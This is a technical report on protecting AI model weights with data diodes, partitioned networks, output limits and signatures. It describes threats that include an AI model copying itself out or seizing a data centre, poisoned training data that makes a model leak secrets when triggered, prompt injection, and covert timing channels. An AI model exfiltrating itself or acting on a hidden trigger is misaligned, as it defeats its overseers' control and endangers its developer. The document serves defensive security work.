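# Data diodes and partitioned networks for delivering model weights to inference servers

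## Why model weights must travel, and who might steal them

Data diodes and partitioned networks control what can enter and leave a group of computers. Military networks and industrial plants already rely on them, and security researchers now propose using them in data centres that run large AI models, to protect the models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. To serve a model, a data centre must copy its weights onto many machines, and those same machines must send answers to the public. The question is whether hardware can let the weights into these machines while preventing them from leaving.

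- A data diode is a device that physically allows data to pass in one direction only, usually with a light source on one side and a light detector on the other. It offers no return path for anything, including the receipts that ordinary network software expects.
- A guard, also called a cross-domain solution, sits between two networks and passes only messages that meet fixed rules on format and content. It can handle traffic in both directions, so its protection is only as good as its rules and the equipment that applies them.
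- An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. Staff carry data across it by hand on discs or USB drives, a habit that malware such as Stuxnet has exploited.
- A partition is a section of a network that connects to the rest only at a few defined points. The inference partition is the section with the inference servers, the machines that hold a working copy of the weights and compute answers.

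### What the weights are, and why every server group needs them

A model's weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who obtains them can run the model, given suitable computers and knowledge of its architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) noted in the conference talk *Security*.

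RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It referred to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored at 8 bits (one byte), 2 terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models had already reached 1 terabyte or more. It advised defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the file in memory, because a 4-bit copy still works decently and, in a model built from many specialised parts, even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if stolen.

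To produce a token, an accelerator (a chip built for this kind of arithmetic) combines the incoming data with the weights, so the weights have to sit in memory close to it. One chip rarely has room for a terabyte, so operators spread each copy over a group of chips. The example model would fill ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no space for anything else. A group can serve only so many people at once, so a large service runs many groups, each with its own full copy. Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit, but ordinary arithmetic requires unencrypted numbers, so every group holds a copy that its hardware can read while the weights are in use.

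### Two routes through a data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. This division makes it possible to trace the weights and a user's request separately.

When training ends, or at a checkpoint along the way, the training cluster writes the weights to the weight store, the storage system that holds the master copies. An inference server that starts up or switches to a newer model fetches the file from the store over the internal network and loads it into the high-bandwidth memory beside its accelerators, where it stays ready for use. The transfer is large but infrequent. The example model takes 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second.

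A user's request comes from the other side, through the front end, which consists of systems that receive requests and return answers but hold no weights. The front end is in the access zone, where the data centre connects to outside networks and checks who is making each request. The front end forwards the text to an inference server, which computes the answer token by token and sends it back the same way. This traffic is light and constant.

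The two routes meet in the inference server. In an ordinary cluster, this server can reach both the weight store and the front end, sometimes through the same network card. It also connects to the management zone, which administrators use to configure machines, monitor their condition and schedule their work. An intruder who takes over an inference server can therefore reach both the copy of the weights in memory and the store it came from. The intruder could send either out over the link that carries answers to users, and at 100 gigabits per second the theft would also take 80 seconds.

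A data diode between the store and the inference servers lets weights flow in but prevents an intruder on a server from sending commands back to the store or browsing the other models in it. The diode does not protect the working copy on the server, whose safety depends on what limits the path out.

### Who might try

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority of them somewhere. When designing a network, it helps to group attackers by where they start.

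An outside attacker has to get in from the internet through a software flaw, a stolen password or the service itself. A carefully worded request can sometimes make a server run the attacker's instructions, as in a January 2023 case cited by RAND involving an online service called MathGPT. An outsider can also train an imitation on the model's answers without breaking in, which is called distillation. Separating networks doesn't prevent this, because the imitator uses only answers that the service is designed to send.

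Insiders already have a badge and a login. Thiergart recalled an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. She added that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops in 2025, where a network partition could not protect them.

An attacker can get into a data centre by compromising a supplier of its equipment, code or services, including the maker of its data diode. Another of RAND's examples is from December 2022, when someone tampered with a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

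A state intelligence service can do all of this at once, and can also intercept communications, break into buildings and act with legal cover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) focuses its threat model for data centres that train frontier models on capable states and sophisticated insiders.

The last attacker is an AI system acting without authorization. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of around 40 people, argued that developers should treat their own models as a new type of insider that might try to copy itself out or take control of the data centre. In her view, no containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but strong containment could delay it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger, in which an adversary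 poisons the training data so that the deployed model gathers secrets and sends them out when triggered. An AI attacker is unusual for a partitioned network because it already runs on the machines that hold the weights and writes the answers that leave them.

### RAND's five security levels

Most writing on the subject uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked which attacks were feasible for which kind of attacker. From this it defined five classes of attacker and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and has a "benchmark", a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions and apply the same scale to research secrets.

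| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access |
| SL4 | Leading state services, in most of their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
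| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Limits on outflow first appear at SL3, as one option for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. RAND describes a server with two interfaces, one that only accepts input and one that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, to keep the yearly total below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights. (RAND converts the hourly figure to about 100 bits per second, but the unit should be bytes.) A setup with a diode for incoming weights and a rate-limited line for outgoing answers would be similar.

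At SL4 the limit covers every copy and every network connection. The weights may exist only in protected setups, from a single device to a whole data centre, that are physically separate except for a few defined connections. Hardware, such as a cable of limited bandwidth, must cap the combined output of all connections at a set share of the weights per year. RAND suggests 5 percent and says the threshold needs more research. For the example model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so it would take 20 years to send out the full file.

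All traffic across the boundary must also pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only requests for inference and, if necessary, training. This hardware is close to a guard, although the report does not use that word. Data diodes have a smaller role in the SL4 benchmark. They send monitoring logs to a separate network where an intruder cannot edit them.

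The first of SL5's two alternatives is a completely isolated network. Information should rarely be taken out of it, and several people must approve each case. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month by all means combined, including paper and discs. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it, so the SL4 cap on network output still applies, and the monthly limit matters mostly for what people carry out by hand. On its own, the monthly limit would be surprisingly loose, since it allows 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of the example model.

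RAND expected this isolated network to house training and some of the research. For serving users, it suggested the second alternative, a tamperproof device that stores the weights, runs inference and fine-tuning, and has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. The report's strictest isolation was therefore meant for models in storage or under study, not for models serving the public.

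These percentages are best read as starting points from people who know attacks well, since the report gives no experiment or derivation behind them. The experts also disagreed sharply. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Opinions on the higher levels ranged from SL3 being enough against anybody to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state.

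RAND also stated that achieving SL5 was not possible in 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Nevo, who led the 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and proposed small pilot sites for inference as a first step. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, says that operators can build such centres today from proven technology, with partitions and data diodes among the main parts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also from 2026, sets out requirements for SL5, the highest level on the scale.

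### Large files in, small answers out

Every group of servers needs a copy of the weights, a terabyte in the example, and a new copy with each new version. A data diode suits this inward flow if the receiving side can work without sending acknowledgements back. The servers also have to send answers out, and these are much smaller. A 500-word answer in English takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the example file is as big as about 330 million of them. But a service with ten million requests a day would still send out a terabyte of ordinary text in about a month, all of it from the machines that hold the weights.

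## What a one-way link guarantees and where the guarantee stops

An ordinary fibre-optic link usually has two glass fibres, one for each direction. Each fibre has a light source at its sending end and a light detector at its receiving end. A data diode uses only one fibre, so the receiving side cannot send light back.

### Inside an optical diode

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a commercial diode part by part. It was written for the diode's maker, the Dutch company Fox Crypto, so that an outside laboratory could evaluate the device under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. The company sought EAL7, the scheme's highest level.

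Data enters Fox Crypto's data diode as light from the sending (upstream) network. A photocell turns the light into an electrical signal, which crosses the inside of an aluminium case to a light source. The light source sends the data down a single fibre to the receiving (downstream) network. The downstream port has no photocell, so light from the receiving side produces no signal in the device. The device contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, so an intruder has nothing to reprogram. It comes in versions for 1 and 10 gigabits per second.

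The upstream side does have two fibres, because network equipment often won't transmit until it detects a signal from the other end, and the diode supplies that signal itself. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode, built from about $70 of parts, that solves the same problem with a fibre splitter. The splitter joins two media converters, which change the electrical signals of a network cable into light. It sends part of the sender's light to the receiver and part back to the sender's own detector, so the sender detects a signal and starts transmitting. Electrical tape covers the receiver's transmit port, which is one obvious weakness of the design because anyone in the room can peel it off. Some commercial diodes that use the same physical principle cost more than $100,000.

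Software can also block one direction of an ordinary link, but the guarantee is weaker. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) treats a hardware diode as unconditionally one-way, because software can't add a transmitter that the hardware lacks. A software diode runs on equipment that can still transmit, so it stays one-way only while its program and settings remain correct. A firewall rule doesn't meet the paper's definition of one-way.

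Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh make two claims for the Fox Crypto device: nothing downstream can tamper with the upstream network, and no information from downstream can reach it. Both claims depend on conditions that the buyer has to meet:

- The diode must be the only connection between the two networks. A buyer may install several, but all of them must point the same way.
- Staff must guard the device as strictly as the more sensitive of the two networks requires, including in storage and transport.
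- Nobody downstream may be able to control its power supply. The upstream port gives off light whenever the device is on, so someone who could switch the power on and off could make that light blink and signal upstream.

Keeping the diode as the only connection is difficult in a data centre, where administrators may manage every machine over one shared network. Story and den Besten's test bench broke this condition for a harmless reason. They also joined their two computers with an ordinary network cable, so that the sender could control the receiver and automate the tests. A similar cable in a working installation would make the diode pointless. (Radio signals, power draw and sound can carry data even where no cable does.)

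### Sending a file without receipts

Most file transfers use TCP, a protocol that needs traffic in both directions. The two computers first exchange three short messages to open a connection. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that was not acknowledged. A diode blocks all replies from the receiver, so a TCP connection through it never opens.

The usual remedy is a proxy computer on each side of the diode. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this arrangement for industrial control systems. To deliver weights this way, the weight store opens a normal TCP connection to the sending proxy, which returns the acknowledgements that the receiver would normally send. The proxy removes the TCP wrapping, puts the data into packets that need no reply, and sends them through the diode. The receiving proxy reassembles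 the file and sends it over a new TCP connection to the machines in the inference partition.

The store does get an acknowledgement, but only from the proxy next to it. If the receiving proxy has crashed or its disk is full, no error reaches the sending side. A computer normally gets another machine's hardware address by sending a request over the local network, but the reply can't come back through a diode, so Story and den Besten entered the receiver's address by hand.

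The 1-terabyte example model crosses a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds. The faster Fox Crypto diode runs at 10 gigabits per second, so the same transfer takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes, before any redundancy. Ten of these diodes in parallel would bring the time back to 80 seconds.

The file divides into 125 million packets of 8,000 bytes. At a loss rate of one in a million, the transfer loses 125 of them. At one byte per parameter, those packets hold 1 million of the model's trillion parameters. The model might well run without them, but the operators would have no simple way to tell harmless damage from sabotage, so the receiving side should reject any file that doesn't exactly match the original.

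The simplest aid is a sequence number on each packet, which lets the receiver put the packets in order and see which are missing. The sender also transmits a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and the receiver then compares it with the hash of the file that arrived. If the two files differ by even one bit, the hashes will almost certainly not match.

Neither of these replaces a missing packet. To make replacement possible, the sender has to transmit extra data in advance. It can send everything twice, which doubles the time to 1,600 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. If losses were independent, both copies of a packet would be lost one time in a trillion, and about one delivery in 8,000 would still be missing data.

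Forward error correction needs less extra data. In the simplest form, the sender follows every ten packets with an eleventh, in which each bit records whether the ten packets have an odd or even number of ones in that position. If any one of the ten is lost, the receiver can work out its bits from the rest. Stronger codes can recover more lost packets. With UDPcast, one of the free programs that Story and den Besten tested, the sender can add 32 repair packets to every 128 packets of data, and the receiver can then rebuild the data from any 128 of the 160. This adds 25 percent to the data sent, so the example transfer takes 1,000 seconds.

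In practice, however, losses are not independent. Story and den Besten sent 1 gigabit of random data through their diode 10,000 times for each combination of settings, first using a minimal program of their own that had no repair mechanism. On Linux, it failed in 18,484 of 400,000 trials. In all but eight of these failures, the receiving program read incoming packets too slowly, so a small memory buffer filled up and the operating system discarded the overflow. This accounted for 99.99 percent of the lost packets. The remaining losses had no known cause and affected about one packet in 50 million.

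At that lower rate, the example transfer would lose two or three packets on average, but the losses came in clusters, with up to 109 packets missing from a single trial. A repair packet sent right beside the data it protects may be lost with it. Story and den Besten therefore designed their own program, pydiode, to send a block of 100 packets and then repeat the whole block. No transfers failed with this repetition switched on, though a burst as long as the worst one they recorded could still remove both copies of some packets. Another program, lidi, uses forward error correction. It failed in 0.7 percent of trials at its standard setting of 2 percent repair data, and needed 50 percent before every transfer succeeded. Story and den Besten concluded that forward error correction was neither necessary nor sufficient, and advised developers to make the receiver fast enough before adding repairs.

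These results are encouraging for weight delivery, but the tests were small relative to a large model. Ten thousand transfers of 1 gigabit add up to 1.25 terabytes, so each perfect score covers little more than one copy of the example model. A setting that failed on only one transfer in 10,000 would deliver the full terabyte intact less than half the time. The equipment was also slow. At 1.61 seconds per gigabit, the fastest reliable setting (lidi's) would take about three and a half hours to transfer the example model. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, the receiver would have a hundredth of the time to process each packet. Commercial products may handle this speed well, but Story and den Besten found that vendors publish no reliability figures.

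A new version of the weights doesn't have to arrive within seconds, so the sender can transmit the file in a loop. The receiver can keep the good packets from the first pass and fill the gaps from the second. Only one complete copy of each version needs to cross the diode, because a staging server inside the inference partition can pass copies to the server groups over ordinary two-way links. Delivery is still possible without acknowledgements, but it takes more time and storage and some special software.

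### The guarantee on each path

A diode that carries files from the weight store to the inference partition protects the store from an intruder on an inference server. The intruder can't alter the master copies or use the store to reach the outside. The servers also can't request a file when they start up, so someone on the store's side has to decide what to send and when, and the staging server has to keep a copy ready. That copy is in the inference partition, so it is as exposed as the copies in the accelerators' memory.

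The prompt path carries users' text through a diode from the front end to the inference partition. No data can leave the partition by that cable, even if an attacker controls every machine at both ends. But the diode forwards all data without interpreting it, so it also lets through prompts that exploit flaws in the serving software.

Answers travel from the inference partition to the front end. A diode on this path stops anyone on the internet from attacking the servers through this cable, but it doesn't protect the secrecy of the weights, because it carries a stolen file outward as readily as an answer. Together, the diodes allow data to flow all the way from the weight store to the public.

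### Why secrecy and integrity conflict

Two models from computer security show why no arrangement of diodes can solve this. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the American research organisation MITRE, published one in 1973. It protects secrecy by giving each system a level and allowing information to flow only to systems at the same or a higher level. Story and den Besten point out that if nothing can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken it over.

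The Biba model deals with integrity, meaning that data and programs are correct and free from tampering. It reverses the confidentiality rule, allowing information to flow from a more trustworthy system to a less trustworthy one but not back, because less trustworthy sources can't corrupt a system that accepts no data from them.

The weight store and the inference partition both hold the weights, so both rank high for secrecy, while the front end ranks low. For integrity, the store ranks highest, the inference partition second because it has to process text from strangers, and the front end last because it faces the internet. Applying the models to these levels gives the following results.

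| Flow | Secrecy rule (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity rule (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight store to inference partition | Permits | Permits |
| Inference partition to weight store | Permits | Forbids |
| Front end to inference partition | Permits | Forbids |
| Inference partition to front end | Forbids | Permits |

Between the store and the inference partition, a diode enforces both security models. It blocks the one flow that the integrity rule forbids and permits a flow that both rules allow. Between the inference partition and the front end, each direction breaks one of the rules. Prompts break the integrity rule because they bring untrustworthy data into a more trustworthy system, and answers break the confidentiality rule because they leave a system full of secrets. An operator who obeyed both rules would have to cut the connection entirely, so the inference servers could not serve users.

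Many other users of diodes avoid this conflict because they need data to flow in only one direction. An intelligence agency can import public information into a secret network, and a power plant can export its meter readings. A public AI service has to break both rules all the time, so its security depends on how closely the operator controls the exceptions.

### What two opposed diodes add

Two diodes pointing in opposite directions can carry both prompts and answers, but together they form a two-way connection. An attacker can send a prompt containing hidden malicious instructions through the first diode, and the server can run them and return the result in an answer through the second. The attacker can then read the result and send the next instruction. Physically, the pair resembles the ordinary fibre link described at the start of this section, with one fibre out and one fibre back.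 It also violates Fox Crypto's condition that all units point the same way, so the two claims in the security target no longer hold for the connection as a whole.

The pair still has some advantages over an ordinary link. The proxies end every network session at the boundary, so an attacker can't simply open a remote login to an inference server and must instead fit each instruction inside a message that the proxies accept. This protection depends on how secure the proxies' software is, and a determined attacker could still build a makeshift login out of prompts and answers.

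New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says in its security manual that diodes require separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to break in and to take information out. Separate paths are also easier to inspect. Isode, a software company, argues that if messages flow in only one direction, a guard can check each one separately against fixed rules. With a two-way protocol, such as the one for sending email, the rules also have to account for timing and order. Isode sells such a guard, but its reasoning is sound. A prompt checker could require plain text below a certain length, and an answer checker could enforce a different format, without either having to follow a conversation.

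The operator can also fix the capacity of each direction in hardware. The service in the earlier example, with ten million requests a day, needs only about 3 megabits per second on average for its answers. The operator could limit the outgoing link to that speed while the incoming weight link still ran at 100 gigabits per second. An ordinary network link generally has the same speed both ways, so a thief would have far more outgoing capacity than the answers need. This limit is the only advantage of the pair that directly slows the theft of weights, and it comes from the slow link more than from the diode.

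### How acknowledgements can carry secrets

Since missing acknowledgements cause so much trouble, a designer might want to let only acknowledgements travel back across the link. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory studied this compromise in the 1990s for messages sent from a less secret system, "Low", to a more secret one, "High". Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, pointed out that the link is unreliable without acknowledgements and can be insecure with them. High controls when each acknowledgement goes out, so the timing can leak information to Low even if every acknowledgement is the same.

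Suppose a spy program runs on each side. The program in High signals a zero by waiting a short time before it acknowledges a message, and a one by waiting twice as long. The program in Low measures the delays and records the bits. Such a hidden path is called a covert channel.

Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much it can carry. Let *d* be the shortest possible delay, so that a zero takes *d* and a one takes 2*d*. Any sequence of total length *k* ends in either a zero or a one. The number of possible sequences, *N(k)*, therefore follows the rule

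*N(k)* = *N(k − d)* + *N(k − 2d)*

This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers. For long sequences, the number of possibilities grows by a factor of about 1.618 in every interval *d*, and the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, about 0.69 bits per interval. If High also uses delays of 3*d*, 4*d* and so on, the capacity rises towards one bit per interval. (The calculation assumes delays in whole multiples of *d*. A program in Low that could distinguish finer differences would receive more.)

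With a shortest delay of one millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second, and the example model would take about 250 years to leak. With a delay of 10 microseconds, which a fast network inside one building might achieve, it would take two and a half years. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would leak in about a quarter of a second even over the slower channel. For this reason, Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge the danger.

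The Pump is a trusted device between the two systems, Low and High. It stores each message from Low in a buffer and sends the receipt itself, then delivers the message to High separately. As long as the buffer has room, High's reaction time doesn't directly determine when Low gets its receipt. But a spy program in High could stop accepting messages until the buffer filled up. The Pump would then have to wait for High to remove a message before it could accept another from Low, so High would again control when Low gets its receipts.

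To prevent this, the Pump adds a random delay to each receipt and adjusts the average delay to match High's recent speed. If High slows down, the receipts slow down too, so Low sends less and the buffer tends not to fill. The random delays have no fixed maximum. If they did, High could send an unmistakable signal by waiting longer than the maximum. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the capacity falls by at least a factor equal to the number of messages the buffer holds, with almost no loss of speed when no spy program is present. With room for 100 messages, the 1,000 bits per second would fall to 10 or less. They did not fully prove this limit, because they relied on a qualitative argument for an attack in which High manipulates only the average delay, calling a complete analysis complicated.

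The laboratory went on to build the Pump (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, *The Pump*). Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues were still developing new mathematical models of its covert channel 17 years after the first paper (*Directed information and the NRL network pump*, 2010).

In an AI data centre, the harm receipts can do depends on which path carries them. On the path for prompts, they would give the inference partition another way to signal to the front end, and the sender of a prompt might well be the thief. On the path for weights, the store already has the file, so the danger is that an intruder in the inference partition could pass instructions to a spy program in the store. A true diode removes both channels. It can't stop answers from carrying information in their timing, so an operator who limits only the length of answers will miss those extra bits.

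### Why the weights still need a signature

A diode controls the direction of data but not its content. Srinivasan and Vasu list what an attacker could send through a one-way channel, including packets that crash or take over the receiving program, files that expand until they fill the memory, and poisoned model weights. They treat this as a critical gap that isolation alone doesn't close, even though they have applied for a patent on a design that relies on one-way channels.

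A hash sent with the weights reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who replaces the file can calculate a new hash and send that too. A digital signature is harder to forge because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The people who release the model sign it with that key, and the inference partition checks the signature with a matching public key that staff installed beforehand. The secret key should stay out of the weight store and the sending proxy, because an intruder there could use it to sign a false model.

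The signature should cover the model's name and version number as well as the weights. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an older model with a known weakness, and its genuine signature would pass the check. One-way delivery also makes it harder to cancel a stolen signing key, because the inference partition can't go online to look up a list of cancelled keys. Staff must send the cancellation through the diode or carry it in by hand.

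Srinivasan and Vasu require the receiver to check the signature before it processes anything else. But a terabyte file arrives in millions of packets, and the receiver must reassemble them before it can check a signature on the whole file. The reassembly program therefore handles data from a source it has not yet verified, so it is better if the program is short enough for experts to read in full. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own and uses more than 887,000 lines from other developers, partly for error correction. Signing each block of packets separately would let the receiver discard false data earlier, but it would require more computation.

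A valid signature proves who approved the weights, but not that they are harmless. If an adversary poisoned the training data, a danger that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the developer would sign the resulting model in good faith. The diode would deliver the model and the signature check would succeed, placing the hidden behaviour inside the inference partition, where it could affect the outside through the model's answers.

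## Published designs for separating weights from user traffic

Since 2024, researchers and standards bodies have published several plans for AI data centres that separate the weights from user traffic. The plans differ most in who may use the model. One sketch serves the public over a low-bandwidth outgoing connection, while a draft standard limits the model to the developer's own staff. RAND's design is for national security and emergency work, where users may accept heavy restrictions. None of these plans describes a finished building, so they show what their authors expect to work.

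### An inner and an outer data centre

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes an AI service split into two data centres. The inner one (the inference partition) holds the weights and generates all the text. The outer one (the front end) communicates with users and has no copy of the protected model. All data leaving the inner data centre crosses a few cables, and the total upload across them is limited.

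Greenblatt assumed that an attacker might take over every inference server. The limit should still stop the attacker from sending out a full copy of the weights, so the design depends on the building, the outgoing cables and the devices that count the bits, not on the servers' software.

The monitors can be simple. A fibre splitter on each outgoing cable sends part of the light to several independent monitors. Greenblatt suggested making some of the monitors with different manufacturing processes, so that one hidden flaw in a chip wouldn't disable them all. They need no internet connection, only a screen that staff can read. The cable should also be too slow to carry the weights in a reasonable time, in case the monitors fail. The computers that operate the cable need protection too, because an intruder there could hide data in the timing of messages.

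Greenblatt thought that making some of the cables in the sketch physically one-way could help, since the inner data centre may receive far more than it sends, but didn't know how hard that would be. Story and den Besten's $70 diode suggests that making a cable one-way is easier than the rest of the design.

If training takes place in a separate data centre, staff can carry the finished weights to the inner data centre by hand, so the weights may not need a cable. The inner building would have thick concrete walls, a single entrance and a metal enclosure to block radio signals. Equipment never leaves once it is inside. Guards search everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other.

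Researchers at the company may use the model more heavily than any customer, so Greenblatt added an intermediate data centre for them next to the inner one. Uploads from the inner data centre to the intermediate one are limited, as are uploads from the intermediate one to the outside. Much research data never needs to leave the local network, so it doesn't count towards the outer limit.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the plan about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break the building's physical security. He put the chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be useful even without a strong guarantee at about 60 percent. The plan does not stop intruders from running their own requests on the hacked servers and taking only the results, which might be a few pages of text. Greenblatt considered this less harmful than theft of the weights but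 still a potentially huge problem.

### NIST's zones and their two exits

Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft groups machines into four zones by function, so the zone boundaries don't necessarily follow the location of the weights. User traffic enters the access zone through an "AI gateway", which chooses a server for each request and counts the tokens. The gateway can also filter content and limit each user's request rate.

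The access zone has a second opening, the data transfer node, which moves large files at high speed in both directions between outside storage and the data centre's own. It would be much more useful to a weight thief than the gateway, where a terabyte leaving as chat answers should look unusual. An operator who limits traffic only at the gateway would leave this larger exit open. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of both incoming and outgoing gateways, but they present this as an extra for those sites.

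The draft also describes services that are harder to fit behind a narrow outgoing line. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up documents before it answers, often in a company's own files or in the cloud. AI agents may exchange data with outside systems many times during one task. Each search term or command the model writes is outgoing data, like an answer. In Greenblatt's layout, the front end could fetch the documents and send them in with the prompt only if it could tell in advance which ones the model would need.

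Operators of AI data centres often use software to separate workloads, dividing machines into virtual machines and containers, which are isolated workspaces that share the same hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker may break out of a workspace and reach the underlying machine. A boundary between virtual machines therefore protects the weights much less than a boundary between separate machines connected by one known cable.

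The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to other work. NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. The document is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts.

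For less extreme threats, RAND also recommends ordinary measures. Its *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encryption, restricted access and secure servers for a deployed model's weights, and lists no diode among its weight controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months to protect against organised criminals and insiders. A new building with one-way links takes longer to plan, and fewer operators face threats that would justify it.

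### An air-gapped network for the developer's own staff

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. By then its technical side had about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

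The Task Force's SL5 Network is intended mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. The Task Force expects such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so the network has an air gap from all outside networks and no part of it can be open to the public. The strict rules apply to "covered models", which the company judges dangerous enough to need this protection. It could still sell access to weaker models from an ordinary data centre.

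The network has two layers. The outer layer can include several data centres and city offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link uses two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of the Weight Enclaves, which contain every system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights, whether for training, inference or research into the model's inner workings. Each enclave must fit within a single facility.

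Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. The Task Force intends this limit to prevent theft of the weights even if all other defences fail, which is also Greenblatt's aim. Any transfer too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. This is a minor inconvenience for the 1-terabyte example model, which fits on one drive. It is a bigger problem for training a single model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. The Task Force speculatively suggests that they could instead exchange updates daily on physical media. Whether any long-distance link could be safe enough to make this unnecessary is listed as an open question.

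Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run inside an enclave, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. AI systems that design and run their own experiments do so in confined environments outside the enclaves, so a harmful program written by an AI system wouldn't run on the machines that hold that system's weights. However, every program the model writes for an experiment has to cross the enclave's boundary and uses some of the outgoing limit.

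Signing does not prevent the "composition attacks" that the Task Force warns of, in which an intruder combines several approved operations to send out data that none of them would release alone. The Task Force found that current accelerators have no way to prevent them. Among other remedies, it suggests allowing only a fixed set of operations that designers have verified individually and in combination.

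The Task Force wrote its standard as additions to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. The additions to control AC-4, which covers where information may travel, require all outside data to wait in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes automated screening. People review anything suspicious. NIST mentions one-way hardware as one possible method under AC-4, but the Task Force's additions do not require it, so a company could move the approved data inward by diode, by guard or on a disc.

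This screening is the weakest part of the plan. The Task Force admits that no existing method reliably detects text or data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to manipulate an AI model. A diode wouldn't help detect it either.

The standard also relies heavily on staff. At least two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and one of them must hold the highest of five clearance levels. No one may be alone in the protected area. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

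### Putting the user inside the partition

Srinivasan and Vasu remove the outgoing path. In their design, an AI terminal runs the model on its own hardware and receives data by broadcast or through a diode. It gets its encryption keys over a separate optical channel. The user sits at the terminal and reads the answer there, so the terminal does not need to transmit anything.

This is a sensible way to protect a user's questions, and it satisfies the secrecy rule that a public AI service has to break. It does little to protect a developer's weights, because each terminal needs its own working copy. Someone who steals a terminal has the model, or at least an encrypted copy in a machine that can decrypt it. The model must also be small enough to run on a single terminal.

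### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for a building that only runs trained models. The design uses strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified protocols between the partitions, which RAND calls realms. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and formal verification mathematically proves that a system follows its rules. RAND wants to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the inference data, which includes what users send. This is broader than Greenblatt's aim of keeping the weights from leaving.

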